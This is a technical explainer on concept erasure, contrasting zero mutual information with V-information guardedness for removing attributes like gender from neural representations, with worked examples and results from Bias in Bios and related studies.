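# Removing an attribute from a representation: zero mutual information and protection against a chosen class of observers

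## Attributes, representations and observers

Concept erasure refers to machine-learning techniques for removing one chosen piece of information, such as a person's gender, from the numbers that a model computes about that person. Most of these techniques leave the model unchanged and edit the numbers afterwards, so that whoever receives them should be unable to work out the gender. Whether an edit has succeeded depends on who is looking and what they can compute. Researchers use two definitions of success, and the same set of numbers can meet one and fail the other.

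### What a representation is and how an attribute gets into it

In a neural network that classifies photographs or texts, the early part, called the encoder, turns the input into a fixed-length list of numbers, the representation Z. The last part uses Z to predict the task label, W, which is what the model is built to predict. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, studied a small face classifier whose last representation held 64 numbers, from which a final layer predicted whether the face was a man's or a woman's.

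Representations often leave the system that computed them. Some applications encode a photograph on a phone and send Z to a server that finishes the calculation, partly so that the photograph stays on the phone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing practice in medical research of sharing representations instead of scans, because the files are smaller and another hospital can train a small classifier on them with little computation.

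Ordinary training does not push an encoder to discard information the task does not need, so Z tends to carry more than W. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained encoders on tweets for two tasks: predicting whether a tweet had contained a happy or an unhappy emoji, and predicting whether it had mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that a blind guess at the author's race, gender or age would be right half the time. A second classifier, trained only on the representations, recovered race with 64.5% accuracy from the emoji encoder and 71.5% from the mention encoder. It also recovered gender (60.1%) and age (59.4%) from the mention encoder. The race figures are probably inflated, because the race labels came partly from the words in the tweets. The gender and age figures are less likely to be inflated, because annotators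 assigned those labels by looking at users' profiles.

A representation leaks more about an attribute when that attribute is correlated with the task label, because training preserves information that helps with the task. When Elazar and Goldberg skewed the training data so that race and emoji sentiment were correlated, recovery of race from the emoji encoder rose from 64.5% to 73.5%.

A representation can also reveal an attribute that is not correlated with the label the network was trained to predict. From the representations of their gender classifier, Song and Shmatikov could infer race with 62% accuracy, against 43% for always guessing the most common race. When they retrained the classifier on faces of a single race, they could still infer race with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy, depending on which race they used. Learning to classify gender seems to teach a network general facial features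 that also reveal race.

### Why people want an attribute gone

The oldest motive for removing an attribute is fairness. A lender or an employer may want a decision that does not depend on race or gender, but deleting that column from the data does little when the rest of the data reveals it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to screen job applicants. When the prompts included realistic details such as a company's name and culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. Anonymising the résumés did not solve the problem, because the models also reacted to the college an applicant had attended. Karvonen and Marks therefore computed the models' average internal representation for each group, took the direction in which the averages differed,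 and moved every applicant's representation to the midpoint along that direction. The gap fell below 2.5% in every test and usually below 1%.

Privacy is different because an attacker may have no interest in the task. In the case that He and colleagues examine, a hospital releases representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. These representations can also reveal whether the patient had a chest tube, and therefore past invasive treatment. The hospital does not know who will look for this information or what tools they will use.

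Some researchers erase an attribute to learn how a model uses it. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) removed grammatical information (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from every layer of large language models to measure how much the models relied on it. In this experiment, the only observer of the edited representation is the rest of the model.

### Erasers, observers and probes

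Each of these cases has an attribute to remove, A, and an eraser, a function that edits the representation Z to remove A. LEACE, the method of Belrose and colleagues, is an eraser that makes the groups' average representations equal while changing Z as little as possible.

An observer is anyone, or any model, that tries to predict A from the representation. Examples include the lender's scoring model and a curious hospital that has obtained the X-ray data.

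A probe is an observer that a researcher trains as a test. Researchers often report that an attribute is gone when a probe trained on the erased representations does no better than chance, an inference that needs care even with a good probe. Elazar and Goldberg also trained an encoder against an opponent, a classifier that tried to guess the author's race while the encoder learned to make it fail. The opponent ended at 49.0%, no better than chance. A new classifier of the same design, trained afterwards on the finished representations, reached 56.0%, so they still contained race information that the opponent had failed to find.

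### The Bias in Bios dataset

Many erasure experiments use the dataset from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which contains 397,340 short English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. De-Arteaga and colleagues extracted them by looking for lines that begin with a name and then state an occupation. The dataset covers 28 occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) down to rapper (1,406), and the median biography has 72 words or punctuation marks. The task is to predict the occupation after the opening sentence, which states it, is removed. For example, a classifier should answer "nurse" for a text that mentions years of experience in weight-loss surgery, patient support and diabetes. The attribute is gender, which De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred from the pronouns. They note that this binary label is a simplification and leaves some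 people out.

Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test portion of the dataset. A classifier based on which words appear in a text correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women were 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly identified. The harm is that a recruiter who relied on the classifier would see a smaller share of women among surgeons than there really is.

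De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and words such as "she" and "his", then tested whether gender was still predictable. The test used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations so that occupation could not help predict gender. A probe on word occurrences was correct 65.5% of the time, and a neural network 68.2%, where chance is 50%. The deletion had left in words like "husband" and "mother", and the researchers concluded that removing every word correlated with gender would not be feasible.

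Later experiments usually pass each biography through a language model and take the resulting vector as Z. After erasure, they report the accuracy of a gender probe, which should fall to chance, and of a profession classifier, which should stay high. Chance is above 50% on the full dataset, and Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, treat a gender accuracy of around 56% as roughly random. At that level, their eraser kept about 74% accuracy on professions. In their comparison, two versions of an earlier eraser, from Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, kept profession accuracies of 56% and 61%.

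### Measuring a guess in bits

Accuracy is a coarse way to score an observer because it ignores how sure the observer was. Log loss takes confidence into account. The observer assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the penalty is −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability assigned to the true answer.

Take a fair coin. An observer who says "half heads, half tails" pays −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit on every toss. An observer who insists on 90% heads pays only 0.15 bits when heads comes up but 3.32 bits for tails, an average of 1.74. No stated probability does better than 1 bit on a fair coin. That lowest achievable average loss is the entropy of the coin, and for any attribute A it equals

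H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where the sum runs over the possible values a and p(a) is how often each occurs. A coin that really does land heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits. It is easier to predict, so the best forecaster loses less.

Now suppose that someone sees a toss of the fair coin and reports the result, but reports wrongly one time in ten. An observer who hears the report should put 90% on what it states, and will then lose 0.47 bits on average, down from 1 bit. The drop, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the report and the coin. For an attribute and a representation,

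I(Z;A) = H(A) − H(A|Z),

where H(A|Z) is the lowest average loss that any observer can achieve after seeing Z.

The word "any" matters in that definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) show why in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, where the observer is an agent who may choose only from a given set of predictors. When the set contains every possible predictor, the agent's lowest loss is the ordinary entropy, and the drop in loss from seeing the representation is the ordinary mutual information. A smaller set can leave the agent with a higher loss.

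### Four points

The two definitions of removal can give different answers even in a very small example. Let Z be a pair of numbers that takes one of four values with equal probability: (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1) or (−1,−1). Let A be "same" if the two signs agree and "different" otherwise. Each value of A occurs half the time, so an observer who has not seen Z incurs a loss of 1 bit.

The "same" group consists of (1,1) and (−1,−1), and the "different" group consists of (1,−1) and (−1,1). Both groups have mean (0,0), but a person who sees any single point can determine A by checking whether its two coordinates have the same sign.

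A linear model cannot make that comparison. It computes a score of the form w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + b, where z₁ and z₂ are the two coordinates and w₁, w₂ and b are numbers fixed in training, and it converts the score into a probability of "same" (high scores give probabilities near 1, and a score of zero gives one half). One can choose the numbers so that the model looks quite good. With the score z₁ + z₂ − 1 it leans the right way on three points out of four:

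| Point | A | Score | Probability given to the true answer | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | same | 1 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| (1,−1) | different | −1 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| (−1,1) | different | −1 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| (−1,−1) | same | −3 | 0.05 | 4.40 |

The average loss is 1.44 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit the observer would get by always answering "fifty-fifty". The model gave a high probability to the wrong answer on the last point, and this raised the total loss above the fifty-fifty baseline by more than the other three points lowered it.

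Other weights do not help. Both groups have mean (0,0), so the score averages b over the "same" points and over the "different" points, whatever the weights are. Raising the score of one point in a group lowers the score of its partner by the same amount, and log loss rises more at the point whose prediction gets worse than it falls at the other. Training with log loss therefore drives both weights to zero, and the model predicts a probability of one half everywhere. Belrose and colleagues proved more generally that when the groups have equal means, no linear model beats a constant guess under log loss or any other convex loss (one for which the loss at an average of two predictions never exceeds the average of their two losses).

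Whether A has been removed from Z depends on the observer. For a linear model trained with log loss, A has been removed completely. But an observer who multiplies the two coordinates gets +1 for every "same" point and −1 for every "different" one, so none of A has been removed for that observer, who can predict it with a log loss of 0 bits.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) uses a similar example, with a cluster of points in each quadrant of the plane, and describes two standards for whether an attribute has been removed. The stricter standard requires zero mutual information, which means removal against every observer. The four points fail it because I(Z;A) is 1 bit, the maximum for a balanced binary attribute. The weaker standard uses V-information and requires removal only against a stated class of observers, V. The four points pass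 when V is the class of linear models.

Researchers currently use both standards. Akbari and colleagues treat protection against all adversaries as the goal of concept erasure, while LEACE guarantees protection only against linear classifiers. Simai and colleagues say practitioners have had to choose between linear erasure, which has proofs but is incomplete, and nonlinear erasure, which does better in experiments but has lacked comparable guarantees.

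## Zero mutual information, or removal against every observer

The stricter standard of removal requires I(Z;A) = 0, so that even the best possible observer predicts A no better than someone who never saw Z.

### The same distribution in every group

An observer who sees a particular value z should, by Bayes' rule, give the attribute value a the probability

P(a|z) = P(a) × P(z|a) / P(z),

where P(a) is the base rate (how often a occurs in the whole population), P(z|a) is how often z occurs within group a, and P(z) is how often z occurs overall. If Z has the same distribution in every group, P(z|a) equals P(z), and the observer is back at the base rate whichever z appears. No predictor can then beat a constant guess. It makes no difference whether the predictor is a linear model or a huge neural network, or whether the score is log loss or accuracy.

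Conversely, if some z is more common in one group than in another, an observer who predicts A using P(a|z) has a lower average log loss than one who always predicts the base rate, so I(Z;A) is above zero. Zero mutual information is therefore equivalent to Z having the same distribution in every group, and to no predictor of A beating the base rate under log loss.

Equal group averages are a much weaker requirement than zero mutual information, and the four points meet it without any erasure. An eraser can reach zero mutual information by deleting the second coordinate. Each group then consists of 1 and −1 in equal shares, so an observer who sees a 1 learns nothing about whether the two signs agreed.

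Accuracy can miss a leak when the attribute is unbalanced. Suppose that 10% of the people in a dataset are women and that Z takes two values equally often. Only men have the first value, and 20% of the people with the second are women. "Man" is the best guess for both values, so accuracy stays at 90%. But an observer who sees Z can be certain that half of the records belong to men, and I(Z;A) is 0.11 bits. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) gives the general condition: if one value of the attribute stays at least 50% likely whatever the observer sees, the best guess never changes. This can't hide a leak when the attribute is binary and balanced, because any difference between the two groups' distributions of Z lets some observer guess right more than half the time.

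### Why later computation cannot bring the attribute back

Suppose that someone takes Z and computes something from it, perhaps with a large network, perhaps adding random noise on the way. Call the result Y. The data processing inequality is the theorem that

I(Y;A) ≤ I(Z;A).

An observer who holds Z can compute Y from it, and so can make any prediction that someone holding Y can make. The best loss from Z is therefore no worse than the best loss from Y.

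If I(Z;A) is zero, then I(Y;A) is zero for every Y computed from Z. This suits the hospital that releases X-ray representations, because the guarantee covers even classifiers that nobody has invented yet. But the inequality applies only to computation on Z alone, so an observer who combines Z with other facts about the patient may still learn something about A.

The inequality also implies that an exactly reversible edit leaves the mutual information unchanged. The original representation can be computed from the edited one, so the inequality holds in both directions. Rotating a representation or rescaling its coordinates may make a particular probe fail, but it does not reduce the mutual information.

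### What a small leak allows

An eraser that comes close to zero without reaching it still limits what observers can do. For a balanced binary attribute the limit follows from a short argument known as Fano's inequality. Take an observer who guesses wrong with probability e. That observer can turn each guess into a forecast by putting probability 1 − e on it, and the average log loss of the forecast is

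h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

No forecast based on Z can have an expected log loss below H(A|Z), which here equals 1 − I(Z;A), so h(e) must be at least 1 − I(Z;A). If I(Z;A) is 0.01 bits, h(e) must be at least 0.99, so the error rate e is at least 44.1%. No observer can then be right more than about 55.9% of the time.

| I(Z;A) in bits | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 51.9% |
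| 0.01 | 55.9% |
| 0.1 | 68.4% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% |

For small leaks, the advantage over chance shrinks only in proportion to the square root of the leak. Cutting the leak from 0.01 to 0.001 bits reduces the advantage from 5.9 percentage points to 1.9.

The same inequality turns a probe's accuracy into a lower bound on the leaked information. Elazar and Goldberg's fresh classifier recovered race with 56.0% accuracy from representations on which their first adversary had failed. Sampling error aside, those representations therefore carried at least 0.01 bits about race. The true figure could be much higher, since a better classifier might have been more accurate.

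### An average can hide a full exposure

Mutual information is an average over records, so very different leaks can have the same value. In one dataset, every record might give the observer a weak hint that is right 55.9% of the time. In another, 1% of records might reveal the attribute with certainty while the other 99% reveal nothing. The second dataset leaks 0.01 × 1 bit + 0.99 × 0 bits = 0.01 bits, the same as the first.

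An observer of the second dataset has an overall accuracy of only 50.5%, well below the cap. But if a hospital releases 100,000 such records, the observer can pick out 1,000 patients and learn their attribute with certainty. This may hardly matter for a fairness application, but it would matter to those patients.

The average can even rank two systems in the wrong order. Issa and colleagues repeat an example by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, shown here with a 16-bit secret. One system reveals the whole secret one time in eight and otherwise reveals only that it has not done so. Its output has about 2.17 bits of mutual information with the secret. Another system always reveals the first three bits, so its mutual information is 3 bits. The second system leaks more by this measure, but an attacker who wants the whole secret succeeds at least one time in eight against the first system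 and one time in 8,192 against the second.

Other proposed measures are based on guessing. Issa and colleagues define one of them, maximal leakage, as the logarithm of the largest factor by which Z can improve an observer's chance of guessing any function of the secret. It ranks Smith's two systems correctly, but it averages over outputs and gives the dataset with 1% full exposure only 0.014 bits. In *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022) score each output separately, so a record that reveals a balanced binary attribute scores 1 bit however rare it is. The choice of measure doesn't matter at exactly zero, because each of these measures is zero for every record only when Z and A are independent.

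### What perfect removal costs

An eraser that replaces every representation with the same vector reaches zero mutual information with the attribute but is useless, so the practical question is how much of the original can survive erasure. Below, X is the representation before erasure and Z is the representation after.

In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) look for the eraser that maximises I(Z;X), the information Z keeps about the original, subject to I(Z;A) = 0. Their eraser receives X but not A, so it can also work on records without attribute labels. They assume that X, Z and A each take finitely many values, that Z has more possible values than there are groups, and that no value of X occurs in more than one group.

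The ceiling on I(Z;X) comes from an identity that holds for any three variables:

I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A) − I(Z;A|X).

The first term on the right is zero because the eraser has removed A. The last is zero because the eraser computes Z from X alone, so Z adds no information about A once X is known. That leaves I(Z;X|A), which is at most H(X|A), the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. Without erasure Z could keep all H(X) bits, so perfect removal loses at least H(X) − H(X|A) = I(X;A) bits, which is the information X held about A.

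For the four points, the original pair carries 2 bits, and 1 bit remains uncertain once the group is known, so a perfect eraser can keep at most 1 bit. Deleting the second coordinate keeps exactly that much. An eraser that kept 1.5 bits would leak at least half a bit about A, because an eraser leaks at least as many bits as it keeps above H(X|A).

#### Perfect erasure functions

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reach the ceiling when the groups' distributions are permutations of one another, meaning that the groups have the same list of probabilities attached to different representations. Slides on *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* illustrate this with three groups, each containing four representations with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in some order. The eraser maps each group's representations to the same four outputs, matching them by probability. Each output then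 has the same probability in every group, and someone who knows both the output and the group can work out the original representation. The researchers call such a map a perfect erasure function.

Maximising I(Z;X) does not guarantee that Z keeps useful information. When all the probabilities within a group are equal, any one-to-one matching achieves the maximum. Suppose each gender group contains one nurse and one surgeon. An eraser could match the female nurse with the male nurse or with the male surgeon. Both versions keep 1 bit about X and nothing about gender, but in the second, Z reveals nothing about profession to anyone who does not know the gender.

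When the distributions are not permutations of each other, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a randomised eraser that gives every group the same output distribution. This still achieves I(Z;A) = 0. They state that the ceiling is out of reach in this case, but their derivation of the permutation condition assumes a deterministic eraser. A randomised one with enough outputs can reach it, as a small example with two equally large groups shows:

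| Original | Group | Share of its group | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | men | 50% | always 1 |
| x₂ | men | 50% | 2 (four times in five) or 3 (one in five) |
| x₃ | women | 90% | 1 (five times in nine) or 2 (four in nine) |
| x₄ | women | 10% | always 3 |

Both groups produce outputs 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 50%, 40% and 10%, so the output carries no information about gender. The output and the gender together determine the original, so the eraser keeps the full H(X|A), 0.73 bits. If it had given both groups the men's 50–50 distribution, it could have kept at most 0.55 bits. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues choose between the groups' own distributions and one found by a search, and leave finding the best common distribution as an open problem.

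They tested their erasers on synthetic data with two groups of 10,000 representations, each made of three numbers. When the groups' distributions were permutations of each other, their method kept the maximum possible information about X, with a measured leak of zero. LEACE kept a lot of information about X but leaked the attribute, while two nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, hid the attribute but lost most of the other information. They measured the leak by training a small neural network to predict the attribute A, so a measured zero means that this network failed to predict it. Only the construction of the eraser justifies the claim about every other observer.

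That construction requires knowing each group's distribution, which is why the assumption of finitely many values matters. That assumption is reasonable for the researchers' example, a fixed vocabulary of English words that each have their own vector, but much harder to defend for representations of new texts, where nearly every vector is unique. For online comments, which an OpenAI model had turned into vectors of 3,072 numbers, they had to estimate the distributions by smoothing over the sample. Their eraser leaked less about religion than the others they tried and retained about as much information as the nonlinear ones, but the proof of zero leakage does not cover estimated distributions.

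#### When the task depends on the attribute

Perfect removal also forces prediction errors when the task label W is correlated with A. By the data processing inequality, any prediction computed from a perfectly erased Z is independent of A, so a classifier must label the same share of men and women as surgeons. Suppose that 12% of the men and 2% of the women in a gender-balanced dataset are surgeons. If the classifier labels 7% of each group as surgeons, it mislabels at least 5% of the men and 5% of the women. With any perfect eraser, the average error is at least 5%, whatever share the classifier labels as surgeons.

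### Reconstruction as a guarantee of what survives

Simai and colleagues reach the same ceiling by training two neural networks together. The encoder turns X into Z, and the decoder learns to reconstruct X from Z and A. Because the decoder receives A separately, the encoder can leave A out of Z without making the reconstruction worse.

Their theorem has two conditions: the decoder rebuilds X exactly, and Z is independent of A. If both hold, then I(Z;X) = H(X|A). The proof is short. Because the encoder is deterministic, independence implies that

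I(Z;X) = H(X|A) − H(X|Z,A),

and exact reconstruction makes the last term zero, since Z and A together determine X. No other deterministic encoding that is independent of A can keep more. In the four-point example, the encoder could keep the first coordinate. A decoder that knows whether the signs agree can then work out the second.

Simai and colleagues also assume that X combines A with remaining content, U, that is not observed directly. U is independent of A, and each combination of U and A gives a different value of X. Under these assumptions H(X|A) equals H(U), so perfect erasure preserves all of the remaining content. With finitely many values, this is the permutation condition in another form, because changing A only changes which value of X represents each value of U, not the probabilities.

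Real biographies do not satisfy the assumption if U is supposed to include profession, because profession and gender are correlated. When U reveals part of A, no eraser can both keep all of U and remove A. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is idealised, and they tested this case on synthetic data in which U consisted of three random numbers and A depended on the first to an adjustable degree. However strong they made the dependence, a probe trained on Z recovered A no better than chance. The first number overlapped with A, so it should become harder to recover from Z as the dependence grew, and it did. The other two remained almost fully recoverable.

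The theorem does not rule out the mismatched nurse and surgeon either. Simai and colleagues' result on changing the attribute while leaving everything else alone uses an added assumption that rules out this mismatch. When the content U has finitely many values, the assumption holds if no two of them are equally likely. The encoder then has only one way to match the groups, so a given U leads to the same Z whatever A is.

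#### The ideal optimum and the trained network

The theorem describes a representation that meets both conditions exactly, but training only pushes the networks towards them. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for statistical dependence between Z and A, both estimated from batches of 16,384 records, and nothing guarantees that either reaches zero. Simai and colleagues say that their guarantees do not cover the convergence of training.

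On the Bias in Bios dataset, a gender probe reached 54.7% accuracy on the erased representations, compared with 53.7% from always guessing the more common gender. Profession accuracy fell from 80.5% on the original representations to 72.3%. Some of that loss is unavoidable because profession and gender are correlated, and some may come from imperfect training, but the experiment does not separate the two. On tweets labelled by whether they mention another user, a statistical test found no dependence between the erased representations and race in any of 20 samples of 1,000 records. With 5,000 records per sample, it found dependence in 13 of 20.

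Simai and colleagues do have a result for imperfect reconstruction. If small errors in X correspond to small errors in U, a low reconstruction error guarantees that the decoder can recover U approximately. This result does not require Z to be independent of A. It limits how much useful content is lost, but not how much an observer could learn about A when training leaves Z nearly, but not exactly, independent of A.

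## V-information, or removal against a stated class of observers

An eraser trained on real data rarely reaches exact independence, and no experiment can test every observer. The weaker standard of removal considers only a restricted class of observers. Xu and colleagues point out that cryptographers have long done the same by considering only adversaries with limited computing power. Encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who cannot break the cipher. V-information applies this idea to prediction. A researcher states which predictors the observer may use, then measures how much the representation improves the best prediction those predictors can make.

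### From a set of predictors to V-information

A predictor f takes either a representation z or no input, written ∅, and returns a probability for each value of the attribute. f[z] denotes the probabilities it returns given z, and f[∅] denotes those it returns without an input.

A predictive family V is a set of such predictors that meets a condition Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If any predictor in V ever returns the probabilities P, then V must also contain a predictor that returns P for every input and when given no input. Many ordinary models meet the condition, because a model with all its weights set to zero gives the same answer for every z.

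The V-entropy of A is the lowest average log loss that predictors in V can reach without seeing Z:

H_V(A) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](A)].

With the representation it becomes

H_V(A|Z) = inf E[−log₂ f[Z](A)].

Both are taken over all f in V. "Inf" means the lowest value that the predictors can reach or get arbitrarily close to. A logistic model (a linear score converted into a probability) can approach certainty but never reach it, so a minimum might not exist.

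V-information is the difference between the two:

I_V(Z→A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A|Z).

*Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) measured V-information on tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. For DistilGPT2, a small language model, the tweets held 0.649 bits about the label, and a list of offensive words accounted for 0.563 of those bits. Both figures are specific to that family of models. A family that handled sarcasm better might extract more from the rest of the tweet.

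### Why the observer must be free to ignore the representation

Without optional ignorance, V-information can be negative. For example, a family might contain only one predictor for the four points. Without an input, it gives each label a probability of 50%. With an input, it gives "same" 90% if the first coordinate is positive and "different" 90% if not. It favors the correct label on two points and the wrong one on the other two, so its average loss is 1.74 bits and the V-information is 1 − 1.74 = −0.74 bits. Optional ignorance requires the family to also contain a predictor that gives each label 50% even when it has an input. The best loss with the input is then 1 bit, and the V-information is zero.

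Optional ignorance also prevents spurious gains. Suppose that 90% of the records belong to men, and that the predictors can assign "man" a probability of 90% only when they receive an input, and must assign it 50% otherwise. The loss would fall from 1 bit to 0.47 when they receive Z, even if Z were random noise. Optional ignorance makes the 90% forecast available without an input too, which removes this gain of 0.53 bits.

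Xu and colleagues prove that V-information is never negative and that it is zero whenever Z and A are independent. It is never negative because the observer can always ignore Z and make the best forecast available without it. When Z and A are independent, a forecast's expected loss does not depend on which z led to it. At least one z must lead to a forecast that does as well as the average over all of them, and the family includes a predictor that makes that forecast whatever the value of Z. Seeing Z therefore cannot reduce the expected loss, so a representation with zero mutual information with A also has zero V-information for every predictive family.

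V-information depends on direction, which is why its notation has an arrow. As the first section showed, a logistic model gains no information about A from the four points. But a logistic model that predicts Z from A gains 1 bit, because A narrows four equally likely points down to two. Mutual information is 1 bit in both directions. Xu and colleagues relate the asymmetry of V-information to one-way functions in cryptography, which are easy to compute and impractical to invert. An eraser has to protect against prediction of A from Z.

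### From mutual information to R-squared

If V contains every possible predictor, it contains the true probabilities P(a|z), and V-information is ordinary mutual information.

A much smaller family gives a familiar statistic. Suppose that the attribute is a number, such as age, and that each predictor returns a bell curve with variance ½. The centre of the curve is a linear function of z, or any constant when there is no input. In natural logarithms, the log loss of such a curve is the squared distance between the true age and the centre, plus a constant that cancels in the subtraction. This leaves

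I_V(Z→A) = Var(A) − (mean squared error of the best linear regression) = Var(A) × R²,

where R² is the share of the variance that the regression explains. Xu and colleagues call this the unnormalised coefficient of determination.

The V-information can be far larger than the mutual information. If ages have a variance of 100 and a linear regression on Z explains 30% of it, the V-information is 30 nats (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). When age and Z are jointly normal, their mutual information is only 0.18 nats. Recording the ages in months multiplies the V-information by 144 and leaves the mutual information unchanged. The V-information is so large because a bell curve with variance ½ puts most of its probability within a year of its centre. The log loss for a prediction that is ten years off is therefore very large, and better centres avoid a lot of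 that loss.

### When a larger family finds more

Xu and colleagues show that enlarging the family never raises either V-entropy. V-information is the difference between the two, so it can rise or fall as the family grows.

Suppose Z completely reveals a balanced binary attribute, and a family's predictors can assign only 90% or 10% to each of the attribute's values. Without Z, every allowed prediction is overconfident, and the loss is 1.74 bits. With Z, the loss is 0.15 bits. The V-information is therefore 1.58 bits, although the attribute has only 1 bit of entropy. Enlarging the family with a predictor that always answers fifty-fifty cuts the V-information to 0.85 bits. Ravfogel and colleagues also use a family limited to two probabilities in one of their proofs.

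The problem goes away for a discrete attribute when every family compared can return the base rate. No forecast made without Z beats the base rate, so H_V(A) equals H(A) for all of these families, and only the loss with Z can differ. V-information then never decreases as V grows, and it never exceeds I(Z;A). Logistic models with an unrestricted intercept meet this requirement, as do most neural classifiers. *LEACE* describes V-information as a lower bound on mutual information, which is correct for families like these but not for the bell curves above.

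Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use a score based on V-information to measure how well one neural network layer can reconstruct another. They divide the reconstruction error by the variance of the target layer, whichever family of maps they use for the reconstruction. Because that baseline is fixed, expanding the family cannot lower the score. They compared thousands of pairs of layers from 58 trained image models under three nested families: rotations, rotations with rescaling, and all linear maps with a constant term. For every pair, the score rose as the family grew. Some layers that looked far apart under rotations alone looked almost identical under the largest family.

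### Three versions of guardedness

Ravfogel and colleagues turn V-information into a standard for erasers, which they call guardedness. If Z is the representation after erasure, the eraser ε-guards it against A with respect to V when

I_V(Z→A) < ε.

The person making the claim has to choose the threshold ε, in bits. Zhang and colleagues use 0.01 bits when testing datasets, because an estimate from finite data can land slightly above or below zero even when the true value is zero.

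The empirical version applies the same inequality to a list of N records instead of the population they came from. It describes how well the best predictor in V can do on those records. Ravfogel and colleagues leave open how far such a result applies to new records.

They also define a version based on accuracy. Let the V-accuracy be the highest share of correct guesses that any predictor in V achieves. The eraser ε-guards Z in this sense when

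(V-accuracy with Z) − (V-accuracy without Z) < ε.

For a balanced binary attribute, the second term is 50%, so the difference ranges from 0 to 50 percentage points. In experiments on Bias in Bios, Ravfogel and colleagues used RLACE, an earlier linear eraser, and found that logistic models predicted gender at most 2% better than always guessing the more common one.

*LEACE* uses a more general definition, based on a chosen class of predictors and a chosen class of losses. The representation is guarded if, for every loss in the class, no predictor in the class beats the best constant prediction. Linear guardedness is the case with linear predictors and all convex losses, and it holds exactly when every group has the same mean representation.

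### The four points under log loss and accuracy

The four points have equal group means, so no logistic model on the two coordinates gets a lower average log loss than always predicting fifty-fifty. The V-information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

If the models can also use the product z₁z₂, which determines A, a weight of 5 on the product cuts the average loss to 0.01 bits. Larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the V-information for this larger family is 1 bit.

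Linear observers can still do better than chance here, even though the smaller family has zero bits of V-information. For example, the rule "answer *same* if both coordinates are positive, otherwise answer *different*" is linear, since it only checks whether z₁ + z₂ − 1 is above zero. It is correct for (1,1), (1,−1) and (−1,1) and wrong for (−1,−1), so its accuracy is 75%.

| What the observer may use | Measure | Without Z | With Z | Gain |
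|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic models on z₁ and z₂ | log loss | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Logistic models on z₁, z₂ and z₁z₂ | log loss | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Linear rules that answer "same" or "different" | accuracy | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| A linear rule, then any probability for each answer | log loss | 1 bit | 0.69 bits | 0.31 bits |

The linear rule misclassifies one point and gets the other three right. Accuracy counts that as one error, however far the point lies on the wrong side. Under log loss, that one point makes a logistic model with the score z₁ + z₂ − 1 do worse than a fifty-fifty prediction. Other convex losses behave similarly. The hinge loss, used to train support vector machines, averages exactly 1 for this score, the same as for a score of zero everywhere. Accuracy is not a convex loss, so the theorem in *LEACE* does not cover it.

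In the last row of the table, the observer applies the linear rule and then picks a probability for each of its two outputs. The rule is always right when it outputs "same" and right two times in three when it outputs "different", so the observer can assign "different" a probability of 67%. This forecast gains 0.31 bits, but its probabilities jump at the boundary, which no logistic model on the two coordinates can reproduce.

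#### What a fitted probe misses

Researchers often train a probe with log loss and then report its accuracy. On the four points, this procedure does not find the 75% rule because training drives the weights to zero. Finding the rule requires maximizing accuracy directly, which is easy with two coordinates but very hard with thousands.

He and colleagues note a similar gap for AUROC, the probability that a random member of one group gets a higher score than a random member of the other. Suppose Z is a single number. In one group it equals 1 with probability 2/3 and −2 otherwise, and in the other group it is always 0. Both means are 0, so Z is linearly guarded, but ranking records by Z itself gives an AUROC of 0.67. The best-fitting logistic probe gives every record the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

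#### What this means for decisions

*LEACE* states that its method provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept. This is true of a linear classifier's average score, which is the same in every group, but not of decisions made by comparing the score with a threshold. On the four points, the 75% rule labels half of the "same" group as "same" and none of the "different" group. Lenders and employers act on decisions, so the gap in decisions is what matters in a fairness application.

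The accuracy version of guardedness does limit how differently a linear yes/no classifier can answer for the two groups. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if an eraser ε-guards a balanced binary attribute in terms of accuracy against linear rules, then the difference between the groups' shares of "yes" answers plus the difference between their shares of "no" answers is at most 4ε. The four points reach this limit, with an accuracy gain of 0.25 and differences of 0.5 each.

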